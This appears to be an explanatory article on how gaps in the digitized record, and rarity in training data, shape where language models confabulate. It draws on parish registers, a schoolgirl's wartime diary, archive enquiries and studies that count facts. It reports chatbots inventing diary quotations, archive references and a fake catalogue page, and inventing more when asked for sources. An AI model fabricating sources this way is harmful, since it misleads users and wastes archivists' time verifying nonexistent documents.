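# How gaps in the digitized record shape where language models confabulate

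## How a record reaches a language model, and what confabulation is

A language model confabulates when it presents as fact a fluent, specific statement that has no basis in any record. The word comes from medicine, where it describes patients with brain damage who fill gaps in memory with false stories and believe them. A language model is a program that writes text. It gets most of its factual content from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text copied mostly from the web. The corpus draws on the digitized record, meaning whatever writing, speech and images exist in digital form. Much of what people have known never entered that record, and the amount that did varies greatly between languages, periods and communities.

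### Learning to predict the next word

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that does come next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The finished model has no copy of the corpus, only its adjusted parameters.

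This works well for a fact that is often repeated. Many documents give Einstein's date of birth, so after the words "Albert Einstein was born on" the model gives nearly all of the probability to 14 March. For somebody whose birthday appears nowhere in the corpus, the model has learned that a date follows these words and what a date looks like, but nothing that favours the right one. The probability spreads over many dates, the program picks one, and the reader gets a well-formed sentence with a specific day and month.

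In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. They class birthdays as arbitrary facts because each has 364 wrong answers and nothing else in the corpus helps to rule those out, whereas spelling follows patterns that recur everywhere. A model's guesses need not be spread evenly across the wrong answers. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on rarely mentioned facts, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe a bias towards generic answers. When the true continuation is rare, a model often does better in training by predicting a common one, so it describes a particular person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant.

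### The path of a parish register

A parish register is a handwritten book in which clergy record the baptisms, marriages and burials in a parish. Ireland's registers illustrate nearly every way a document can fail to reach a language model.

Before a record can reach a language model, someone has to write it. The Irish state began to register all births, marriages and deaths in 1864. Church registers are the only record of most earlier ones, according to the National Archives of Ireland's *Records of birth, marriage & death*. The National Library of Ireland, which filmed the Catholic registers, dates the earliest in some city parishes to the 1740s and 1750s, but those along the western seaboard generally start only in the 1850s or 1860s. The baptism of a child in a western village in 1820 was therefore probably never entered in a register.

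Then the volume has to survive. Parishes of the Anglican Church of Ireland sent many of their early registers to the Public Record Office in Dublin, where a fire destroyed them in 1922. According to The Irish Times' *Irish Roots*, about two thirds of the registers from before 1871 were in the building. Parishes with a fireproof safe were allowed to keep theirs, and some parishes had made copies. A few entries from lost volumes also survive because, after the old-age pension began in 1908, many applicants without birth certificates requested searches of the registers to prove their age. The National Archives of Ireland still holds thirteen volumes of these searches, which sometimes preserve the record of only one person from a whole parish.

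A surviving volume is of little use if nobody can find it. The library of the Church of Ireland publishes a list of all the church's registers, including those still in local custody. This list is independent, meaning that it includes items whether or not anyone has digitized them, so a researcher can use it to compute coverage, the share of a defined body of knowledge that appears in a given corpus. The list of microfilms in the National Archives of Ireland's *Church of Ireland parish records* is less helpful because it gives reel numbers without describing what is on the reels, and readers have to view the films in Dublin.

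The original Catholic registers stayed with the parishes, but the National Library of Ireland microfilmed them from the 1950s, covering records up to 1880. A contractor later converted 550 reels into about 373,000 digital images, which cover more than 3,500 registers from 1,086 parishes and are free to view online. Few collections have been scanned so fully. The US National Archives, for example, has scanned only a small part of its paper records.

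Page images must still be turned into text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software does this, but old handwriting is among its hardest material. The library's images came without any transcript or index, as the genealogy site Timeline's *Catholic Parish Registers Online* points out. When the images appeared, the Irish news site The Journal (2015) warned that readers must already know the parish and the year. FamilySearch, a nonprofit genealogy organisation with billions of scanned records, has the same backlog on a far larger scale. Its *Full-Text Search* now covers nearly 2 billion of them with machine-made transcripts, so far in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The transcripts contain errors, and in cursive the surname Cole can look like Cale or Cele. Newer AI transcription can add errors to the digitized record that are harder to notice. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics*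 (2026) discusses "over-historicization", in which a model produces characters that suit an old document but are not the ones on the page.

Findmypast, a commercial genealogy site, has indexed the library's collection of Irish registers by name, but users can reach the index only through a search form. FamilySearch's transcripts require a login. A web crawler copies pages by following links, and an ordinary crawler does not type surnames into a search box. Most developers who disclose their training data rely on crawls by the nonprofit Common Crawl, whose October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Baack (2024) stresses in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that Common Crawl's data is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it. The Mozilla Foundation, where Baack did this research, explains that the crawler prioritizes domains that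 other sites link to often. The website of a local history society with a page of parish transcripts will seldom be one of them.

Developers then filter the crawled text. According to Baack, they usually keep only one language, most often English, discard pages that a classifier scores as too unlike a reference text such as Wikipedia, and remove duplicates. They may also delete every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. That rule alone would delete an invented but typical entry such as "12 May 1834, Bridget, of Patrick Kelly and Honora Walsh", which has no full stop. Some developers take text directly from libraries instead of the web. *Common Corpus* (2025), an open collection for training, includes large holdings of old books and periodicals, but its heritage material comes only from institutions in the United States and the European Union.

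Suppose the record of Bridget Kelly's baptism gets through all of this and becomes one line among trillions of words. Badhe and colleagues explain that the expected effect of a fact on the model's parameters is proportional to how often the fact appears, and that later updates from more common text can overwrite the effect of a fact that appeared only once. The model may therefore be unable to reproduce the line even though it was in the corpus.

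### Absent, rare and badly recalled

A wrong answer about Bridget Kelly's baptism, like other wrong answers, could therefore have several causes, and the user sees the same confident sentence whichever one applies. The fact may be absent from the corpus because the chain broke somewhere. It may be present but rare, one of the many facts in the corpus's long tail that appear only a few times each. Or it may be common in the corpus, but the model fails to produce it in reply to this particular question.

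*HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of model errors, traced some of those sentences back to training text. It used C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, as a proxy corpus, which is an open substitute for training data that a developer has not disclosed. When Llama models gave the wrong university for a US senator, C4 commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the right one. When models described a meeting between two historical figures whose lifetimes did not overlap, the two names rarely occurred in the same document. These models are several generations old and their error rates are out of date, but an accuracy score for a current model would still not distinguish errors made despite a correct record from errors made without one.

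In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in newer models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the same fact without the article, in different phrasings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all 2,150.

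Rarity reduced recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

This is good evidence that missing text is not the main cause of error on subjects that Wikipedia covers. It is weaker evidence about other subjects, because every fact in the test came from a source that developers are especially likely to train on. The test also treated a subject as "rare" if few people read its article, whereas Bridget Kelly has no article. Other researchers have counted documents directly and found that accuracy rises with the number that mention a fact, so the amount of text still appears to matter.

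The best remedy also depends on this distinction. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, against 5 to 20% of the facts they had not stored. An absent fact usually requires retrieval, which means looking up documents at the time of the question and giving them to the model. Retrieval can make up for a page that a crawler missed or a line that a filter deleted, but not for a register that burned in 1922 or one that nobody has ever scanned.

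### Hallucination, calibration and abstention

Most of the research literature uses a wider word, hallucination, for any false or unsupported output. A wrong date that a model learned from a careless web page is a hallucination but not a confabulation, because it has a basis in a record. It takes work to tell whether an error has such a basis. In *HALoGEN*, 21 of the 29 non-existent software packages that one Llama model recommended appeared in C4, and some such names came from private files inside somebody's project. Some writers prefer "confabulation" because, as *Confabulation* (2024) explains, it does not suggest that a program has sensory experiences.

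Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define hallucination by behaviour, as a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt. They call the error a semantic illusion if some rewording of the question brings out the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. About ten rewordings are enough for a stable label. The test doesn't require access to the corpus, but it cannot distinguish a fact that was never there from one that the model stored but cannot retrieve. Only 35% of the 91 papers they audited defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, so a "hallucination rate" in older results may well include answers in which the model expressed uncertainty.

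A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are right.

| | 100 questions on well-documented subjects | 100 questions on obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, either model | 90 | 30 |
| Confidence stated by model A | 90% | 30% |
| Confidence stated by model B | 90% | 90% |

Model A is calibrated, while Model B is overconfident only on the obscure subjects. Suppose both abstain, meaning they decline to answer or reply "I don't know", whenever their confidence is below 50%. Model A answers 100 of the 200 questions and gets 10 wrong. Model B answers all 200 and gets 80 wrong, 70 of them on obscure subjects.

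An ordinary exam would still rank B first, with 120 points to A's 90, because it awards no points for "I don't know" and deducts none for an error. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring is why confident errors persist through the later stages of training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 50%, the deduction is one point, so A scores 80 and B scores 40.

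But calibration alone does not prevent confabulation. A model that assigns equal probability to 365 dates is perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday, yet if it has to give a date, it will nearly always give a wrong one.

### Whether errors fall where the record is thin

If gaps in the record cause confabulation, confident errors should become more frequent as coverage falls, and a model should do worse on a parish that lost its registers than on a parish that kept them. If poor recall is the main cause, many errors will also occur on well-documented subjects, and adding text will help less than expected. Both can be true, so the useful question is how closely the frequency of errors follows the amount of text.

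Confabulation about sparsely recorded subjects is hard to measure. Researchers need to count abstentions separately, since a model that declines to answer a question about an obscure parish has not confabulated. Subjects with little text also tend to differ from others in more than the amount of text. For instance, words in a small language break into more and shorter tokens, which Badhe and colleagues list as a separate source of error. Test writers also need an answer key, which usually comes from Wikipedia or another digital source, so most tests contain no questions about what the digitized record left out.

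## A wartime diary that is not online, and archive references that do not exist

Testing what a model does with a gap in the digitized record requires a document missing from that record and someone who knows what the document contains. Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, had the wartime diary of a Japanese schoolgirl. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes asking three chatbots about it. Two gave detailed accounts of a diary that does not exist.

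### The diary and the question

The diarist, whom Sand calls Setsuko S., was 16 in the summer of 1944. She was living as an evacuee in the countryside of Shizuoka, Japan, where she went to school and worked in an aircraft factory. She kept the diary as homework, as many Japanese schoolchildren did, but publishers have seldom reprinted such diaries. Setsuko's family had hers printed privately in 2019, and it is not online. Sand translated one paragraph of it for a history course.

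The paragraph, dated 20 August 1944, is about Saipan, a Pacific island that Japan had ruled since 1914 and that US forces had captured the month before. Many Japanese civilians there had killed themselves in the last days of the battle. An American journalist reported the suicides, and the Japanese press exaggerated the story. Setsuko, who never went to Saipan, was responding to a newspaper version that cited the *New York Times*. Her entry praises the dead and ends by wishing to be no weaker than the women who died. Two years later she was working in occupied Tokyo as a nanny for an American family, who helped pay for her to go to college.

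In spring 2026 a strange misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether a language model had acquired the translation. Sand asked Gemini Pro, the standard version of ChatGPT, and DeepSeek: "What did Setsuko S. say in her diary about Saipan?"

DeepSeek correctly replied that there were no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" for such a diary. Gemini Pro described Setsuko as a typist for a company on Saipan and summarized her diary in several paragraphs. According to Gemini, it opened with the words "Now begins our cave life", described American ships filling the horizon, and moved from pride and duty to "profound disillusionment". ChatGPT produced several lines of direct quotation, all false. When Sand asked Gemini and ChatGPT for their sources, both made up more material.

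### Where the invented details came from

The question gave the chatbots only a Japanese woman's name, a diary and an island. It did not mention the battle or place the diarist on Saipan. As Sand points out, she could have been a honeymooner after the war or a resident in the quieter years of Japanese rule. But most English text that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, and both chatbots put her in it. A well-read person might have made the same guess, but neither chatbot presented it as a guess.

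The "cave life" phrase is the easiest detail to trace. Sand searched for it on Google and found that it comes from the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier who may have been on Saipan. Gemini attributed his words to a schoolgirl who was in Shizuoka. Popular accounts of the battle of Saipan often quote the diary, and other soldiers' diaries from the island have long been in print in English. Time magazine, for example, published extracts from one by Taruo Kawacuchi, a corpsman in a division hospital.

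The story of disillusionment is common in writing about war, so Gemini need not have taken it from any single text. The typist's job is harder to explain, though it was an ordinary occupation for a woman of the time. The story of disillusionment also reverses the meaning of the document. The real entry shows a teenager absorbing propaganda and repeating it with enthusiasm, which is why Sand teaches it. A student who relied on Gemini would think the diarist had lost faith in the war.

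The models' praise for the diary also seems to be borrowed from writing about other diaries. Gemini called it "one of the most powerful civilian testimonies", and ChatGPT called it "one of the most frequently cited", though nobody could have cited it frequently. Sand takes this praise as flattery of the user. Another explanation is that most diaries people discuss online are well known, so such praise often appears near the word "diary".

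In each case the chatbot filled a gap with a much better documented thing of the right type. Sand calls this the "lowest common denominator problem". It resembles the bias towards generic answers that Badhe and colleagues describe and fits experiments in which frequent associations displace rare ones.

The same thing can happen when the rarer material is in the training data. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026), a historian at the University of Leeds, reports asking four leading models in June 2025 to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practices, although mainstream environmental research covers them extensively. Each model supplied the missing content when Waddington asked about the omission, so the models evidently had access to it. One eventually replied that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework". A newer model left out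 the same material in March 2026. None of these answers was a confabulation, but they show that models can favor common material over less common material even when the record has no gap.

A model can also invent context for a widely available text, so invented context does not prove a gap in the digitized record. Waddington also gave Gemini a passage from *Mein Kampf*, one of the most widely available texts of the twentieth century, and asked for a source analysis. Gemini attributed it to *The Future of War* by the British military writer Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and interpreted it accordingly.

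### What one question can establish

Sand's test is strong evidence that two widely used chatbots could invent a document's contents in 2026. Because Sand asked three systems only one question, the test gives little evidence of how often they do so or which chatbot is best. DeepSeek gave a better answer, but Sand declined to draw a general conclusion from it.

Answers can change from one session to the next. Waddington asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938, and got a correct reference to a mention of it in Joseph Goebbels's diary. In a later session, the answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. A second attempt might likewise have led DeepSeek to invent a diary and Gemini to abstain.

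A larger comparison, *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval* (Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista, 2026), checked 400 academic references from eight chatbots. Grok and DeepSeek did better than ChatGPT, but no chatbot was entirely accurate. That agrees with Sand's result, but producing a correct reference is a different skill from admitting ignorance of a diary. *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* (Ojala, 2026) describes a test closer to Sand's, in which a journalist made up an idiom about ketchup in a pocket and asked three chatbots to define it. ChatGPT and Gemini gave definitions, and only Claude refused. This was also a single question, but it again shows that a chatbot can decline to invent an answer. Some models have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

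It is unclear whether the chatbots were searching the web when Sand asked. If they were, they could not have found the diary, but they could easily have found pages about the battle, including the "cave life" quotation. Their mistake would then be treating the nearest search results as if they were about Setsuko. If they were not searching, the details came from associations the models had learned in training. The borrowed phrase could have come from either source.

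The test also had no control. To show that the diary's absence from the web caused the inventions, Sand would have needed to ask the same question about similar diaries that are online, or at least in print in English. Some could come from *Leaves from an Autumn of Emergencies*, a 2005 anthology of Japanese wartime diaries that Sand's students also read selections from. If Gemini invented the contents of those diaries equally often, poor recall would be a better explanation than missing text. The original test is now harder to repeat because Sand's article has put a description of the diary and some of its sentences online.

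### Invented references in real catalogues

Sand already had the diary and could compare it with the answers. More often, a chatbot tells someone that a document exists, and they go looking for it.

Lyn James, a family historian who uses the free version of Gemini, described one such search in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors*. She was tracing Richard Beaton, whose will was proved in 1590 at the Prerogative Court of Canterbury, then England's main court for the wills of the wealthy. Gemini listed two more Beaton wills, one for Thomas in 1639 and one for Francis in 1652. James found Thomas's will in the online catalogue of the UK National Archives, but not Francis's. The name Francis was plausible, since Richard's will mentioned a son called Francis.

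Gemini then gave her four references for the missing will, all in PROB 11/221, a real part of the court's records. Each led to the will of a different man. PROB 11/221/421, for instance, belongs to Lazarus Swett. When James asked for an image of the search result, Gemini generated a fake catalogue page with the word "Archives" misspelled. It later said it had chosen numbers that looked plausible for the date and series. Waddington warns that a chatbot's explanation of its own failure is no more reliable than its other output, but the references support this one. Their format and series are right, and only the part that identifies a particular person is wrong. The magazine then asked Gemini for Beaton wills from seventeenth-century Dorset and received five more references, none of which belonged to anyone called Beaton.

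Librarians in other fields also find references built this way. Library staff at the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, looked for a statutory instrument whose number and title did not match. An AI tool appeared to have joined a British number to the title of a Maltese law. An article quoted by Longreads calls references assembled from pieces of genuine publications "Frankenstein" citations. It also reports that some references are entirely made up, so fabricated references often, but not always, borrow from real publications.

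In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives in Geneva document armed conflicts since 1863, published a warning titled *Important notice*. It lists invented catalogue numbers, invented descriptions of documents and references to platforms that have never existed. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives as examples the imaginary *Journal of International Relief* and an imaginary platform called the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. Both names consist of words that real humanitarian organisations often use.

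The ICRC attributes the problem to gaps. It warns that chatbots always produce an answer, even where the sources are incomplete or have nothing on the subject, and that they "cannot indicate that no information exists". That is an overstatement, as DeepSeek's reply to Sand shows, but chatbots do often fail to indicate this. The notice also assures readers that a missing document does not mean the ICRC is withholding information. A false reference could easily suggest a cover-up to somebody looking for a relative who disappeared in a war.

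### How many enquiries are affected

The best-known figure comes from the Library of Virginia, the state's library and archive. Sarah Falls, who heads its work with researchers, told Scientific American that the library estimates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email are ChatGPT-generated. Vergano writes that only "some" of those contain invented citations. Paul's *Librarians can’t keep up with bad AI* later repeats the figure less precisely, applying it to all of the library's reference questions, including those that arrive in person or by telephone.

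The 15% is the share of emails that staff believe a chatbot wrote, and some of those may ask about real documents. Of the roughly 15 AI-written emails in every 100, anywhere from a few to nearly all could cite something that doesn't exist. The library has not published a count. In a 2026 blog post, the Library of Virginia reported that such emails are increasing and "often" cite nonexistent material, including historical documents that the library supposedly holds. "Often" suggests more than "some", but only the wording may have changed.

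Other libraries report the same trend, also without counts. In *AI for Archival Research?*, McQuirter (2026) describes a sharp increase in AI-assisted requests at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, including some for material that does not exist. McQuirter also sees a benefit, because chatbots bring in people who might never have found Hagley's collections. Ojala expected requests for nonexistent articles to decline as the problem became better known, but found that they "keep coming". In *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, Jinio and Lastimosa analysed 19 comments that library workers posted on Reddit in April 2026, and describe a shift towards checking and correcting plausible but inaccurate information. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how widespread that shift is.

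None of this measures how often chatbots invent references. People can often find an item themselves when the reference is correct, so librarians hear disproportionately about the false ones. The number of requests based on false references can also rise while models improve, because more people use them. The Library of Virginia notes that outright falsehoods may be less common than in the early days of chatbots.

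### Proving that a record does not exist

Falls told Scientific American that it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. If a citation to a published article gives a journal, volume and page, a librarian can check that page. Even then, Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University's libraries cannot prove definitively that the article does not exist, as she explained in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026). She can only say where she would expect to find it, and that it isn't there.

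An unpublished letter may exist in a single copy, and an archivist who finds no catalogue entry for it has little evidence that it doesn't exist. Archives often describe a whole box or collection in one entry, so the letter may be in a box that nobody has itemized, or in the wrong folder. The ICRC adds that the citation may be incomplete or the document may be in another institution. At Hagley, chatbots also direct people to new collections that the staff have not yet processed, so a requested item can be real but missing from the catalogue. The will of Francis Beaton was much easier to check because the UK National Archives lists these wills one by one, and each false number led to somebody else's name.

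Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a search finds 95% of the real articles people ask for, but only 40% of the real letters in uncatalogued boxes. The table gives the probability that an item is real after a search fails to find it.

| Requests that are for real items | Published article | Uncatalogued letter |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | 98% |
| 50% | 5% | 38% |

The first row is close to the situation before chatbots, when Marcyk could be "relatively certain" that anything cited existed somewhere, and a failed search was a reason to keep looking. In the second row, half of all requests are for items that do not exist. After a failed search, an article now almost certainly does not exist, but the letter still has a better than one in three chance of being real. The archivist must either continue a search that will probably fail or risk turning away someone with a genuine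 reference. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and will probably limit the time its staff spend on verification.

The size of the holdings makes searching slower still. According to the ICRC's description of its digitization plans, its archivists look for prisoners of war and detainees among millions of files on paper, microfiche and microfilm in several places in Geneva. The index cards from the Second World War alone number more than 36 million. While the ICRC digitizes them, it accepts requests about people held in that war only once a year. It hopes to have a single online platform by the end of 2027, which should make many of these searches much quicker.

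Some archives, including those of the European Parliament and the National Library of Luxembourg, now offer their own chatbots. These use retrieval and cite documents from the archive's index, which makes an invented reference less likely and easier to detect. But Finn and Khosrowi point out in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’* that such a chatbot can search only the sources the archive has chosen to digitize, and that users may mistake those sources for the whole record. A letter the chatbot can't find could still be in a box that nobody has scanned.

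## Counting how often a fact appears in the training data

Sand's question concerned a single document that no model could have read. To measure how errors change with the amount of text, researchers need many questions whose answers appear in a corpus different numbers of times, and a way to count those appearances across hundreds of gigabytes. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) was among the first papers to do this for large models.

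### Documents that mention both the question and the answer

A plain word search would miscount, because one document might call the poet Dante, another might call him Alighieri, and a third might be about a different Dante. Kandpal and colleagues therefore used entity linking, in which software works out which person, place or thing a phrase refers to and attaches an identifier from a reference database. They ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text from five mainly English training corpora, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. This produced an index of the documents that mention each entity.

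They then took questions from two standard test sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and identified the main entity in each question and in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are Dante and Florence, and every document that mentions both counts as relevant.

Co-occurrence is only a rough sign that a document states the fact. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer, another 27% contained something useful, and the rest did not help. But counting either entity alone worked worse, since thousands of pages about Dante are little help with a fact that hardly any of them state. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the question's subject did not predict accuracy.

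The largest model tested was BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters and a public training corpus. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant training documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000. Current models score much higher, but the newer studies below show the same pattern.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure subjects are simply harder by measuring how accurately people answered Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, the opposite of the models' pattern. When the researchers gave models the right Wikipedia paragraph, the models' accuracy followed the human trend. The models therefore struggled with rare questions because they had to answer from memory, not because the questions were hard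 to understand.

The researchers discarded every question with a count of zero because they assumed the entity linker had made a mistake. Their results therefore describe facts that are rare in the corpus, not facts that are absent from it.

### Deleting the documents and training again

The correlation could still have a hidden cause. Facts that appear in many documents might, for example, also involve more distinctive names or simpler relationships. To rule this out, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and sampled 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to the sampled questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest.

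The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, and the deletion made little difference there.

The comparison supports a causal claim because both models answered the same questions, so the names, wording and difficulty cannot explain the drop. The researchers also chose which documents to remove, so no outside factor could have made a fact both scarce in the corpus and hard to learn.

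The comparison was imperfect because the second model had 30% less training, which made it slightly worse in general. Results on untargeted questions would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training, but the researchers reported results only for the questions they had targeted. The experiment also measured the effect of removing text about well-documented subjects, not how much text someone would have to add about an obscure one.

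Adding another web crawl would probably not add much of that text. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents in each of the five corpora, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Different collections mostly share the same strengths and gaps. This also makes an open corpus a more reasonable proxy for a secret one, including when counts are used to warn that a model may be about to answer incorrectly.

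### Predicting errors without seeing the corpus

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so later researchers looked for substitutes for direct counts. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. They wrote 14,000 questions from the database Wikidata, and for nearly every kind of question the models were more accurate about popular subjects. The main exceptions were questions whose answers a model could guess, such as a person's country, which a name often suggests. Accuracy on countries was high even for subjects few people look up.

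In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) counted the scholarly works on each of 24 topics in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and asked 38 models for ten academic references on each topic. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

A program called SourceVerify scored how well each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier matched online catalogues, and a language model scored the reference's relevance. The two scores were multiplied to give a quality score between 0 and 1. Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify, but the program did well when compared with human reviewers. In 301 ratings it never accepted a fabricated reference, though it failed to confirm 17 real ones, all of which contained some error.

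The researchers fitted a formula to the results of 16 models from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

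For a model with 405 billion parameters, the logarithm of 405 is 2.61, so the first term is 3.86. For climate change, the second term is 0.46 × 6.08, or 2.80. The sum is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, and the predicted quality is 0.81. For rural school dropout, the second term is 0.69, so the sum is −0.64 and the predicted quality is 0.35. The table gives the formula's predictions for four sizes of model.

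| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The last row lies outside the range of models used for the fit, but it can be checked against DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. That model scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The formula predicted the score on the common topic almost exactly but overestimated the score on the rare one. One possible reason is that DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, whereas the 16 models in the fit were dense and use all of theirs.

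The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences in training, since models with the same number of parameters differed by as much as 0.23.

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with a theory that a network stores facts as directions in a space with many dimensions. There are more facts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and retrieving one fact brings in some interference from others. If *N* dimensions are available and the directions are close to random, the typical overlap is about 1/√*N*. The model recalls a fact when its signal, which grows with the number of mentions, exceeds that interference. More parameters reduce the interference, and more text strengthens the signal. The researchers say their data fit this theory but do not prove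 it, and other theories could produce the same curve.

*S* is also an imperfect measure of how often a model has seen something. A model that lists ten works on climate change can choose the most famous of 1.2 million, while ten works on rural school dropout are nearly a third of everything in the count. Listing works on school dropout would therefore be harder even if the average paper on each topic appeared equally often in the training data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that *S* mixes the number of facts about a topic with the number of times each is repeated.

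Heavily cited papers appear in more bibliographies, so a model should learn them first. Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled, the median citation count was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model had learned papers that other documents mention less often.

The smallest models mostly repeated a few common items. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Qwen3 8B gave 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Somewhat larger models often named a real paper but gave the wrong year, journal or co-author. When librarians receive citations that combine parts of real ones, the citations probably come from models in this middle size range.

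### Questions that only large models can answer

If larger models know rarer facts, we should be able to estimate a model's size from the obscurity of what it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) applies this idea with 1,400 questions that a model cannot answer by reasoning, such as the founding year of a museum or the specialism of a little-known computer scientist. Someone who knows only that a museum was founded between 1500 and 2025 needs about nine more bits of information to identify the year. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found in controlled experiments that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model needs many parameters to know many such facts.

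Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing size. A question went into the tier of the first reference model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier was for questions that none of them could answer. Li then tested 201 models, 93 of which were open models of known size. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy those 93 models gained, on average, for every tenfold increase in parameters.

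| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 points |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 28 |
| 4 | 235 billion | 30 |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 8 |
| 7 | None | 2 |

The gains are small at both ends of the table, because even small models already know most of the facts at the top and few open models are large enough to know any at the bottom. In the third tier, by contrast, accuracy rises from almost zero for models with under a billion parameters to 97% for the largest open models. Some closed models do better than open ones in the lower tiers. In the sixth, GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions correctly, while DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5%, or 46% when DeepSeek reasoned first. In the seventh, the best models answered between 22% and 28% correctly, and some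 of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

The method is partly circular, because the tiers depend on which models got which questions right. But the tiers match an outside measure of obscurity. The median number of citations for the computer scientists in the questions falls from 6,859 in the third tier to 325 in the seventh.

Li produced the first version of the paper in about four days with AI agents, and it estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that the code scored small models too generously and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to around 1.5 trillion, and Li agreed that the method could not reliably give the size of a closed model. In the revised version, which removes the faulty scoring and the ambiguous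 questions, size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among open models.

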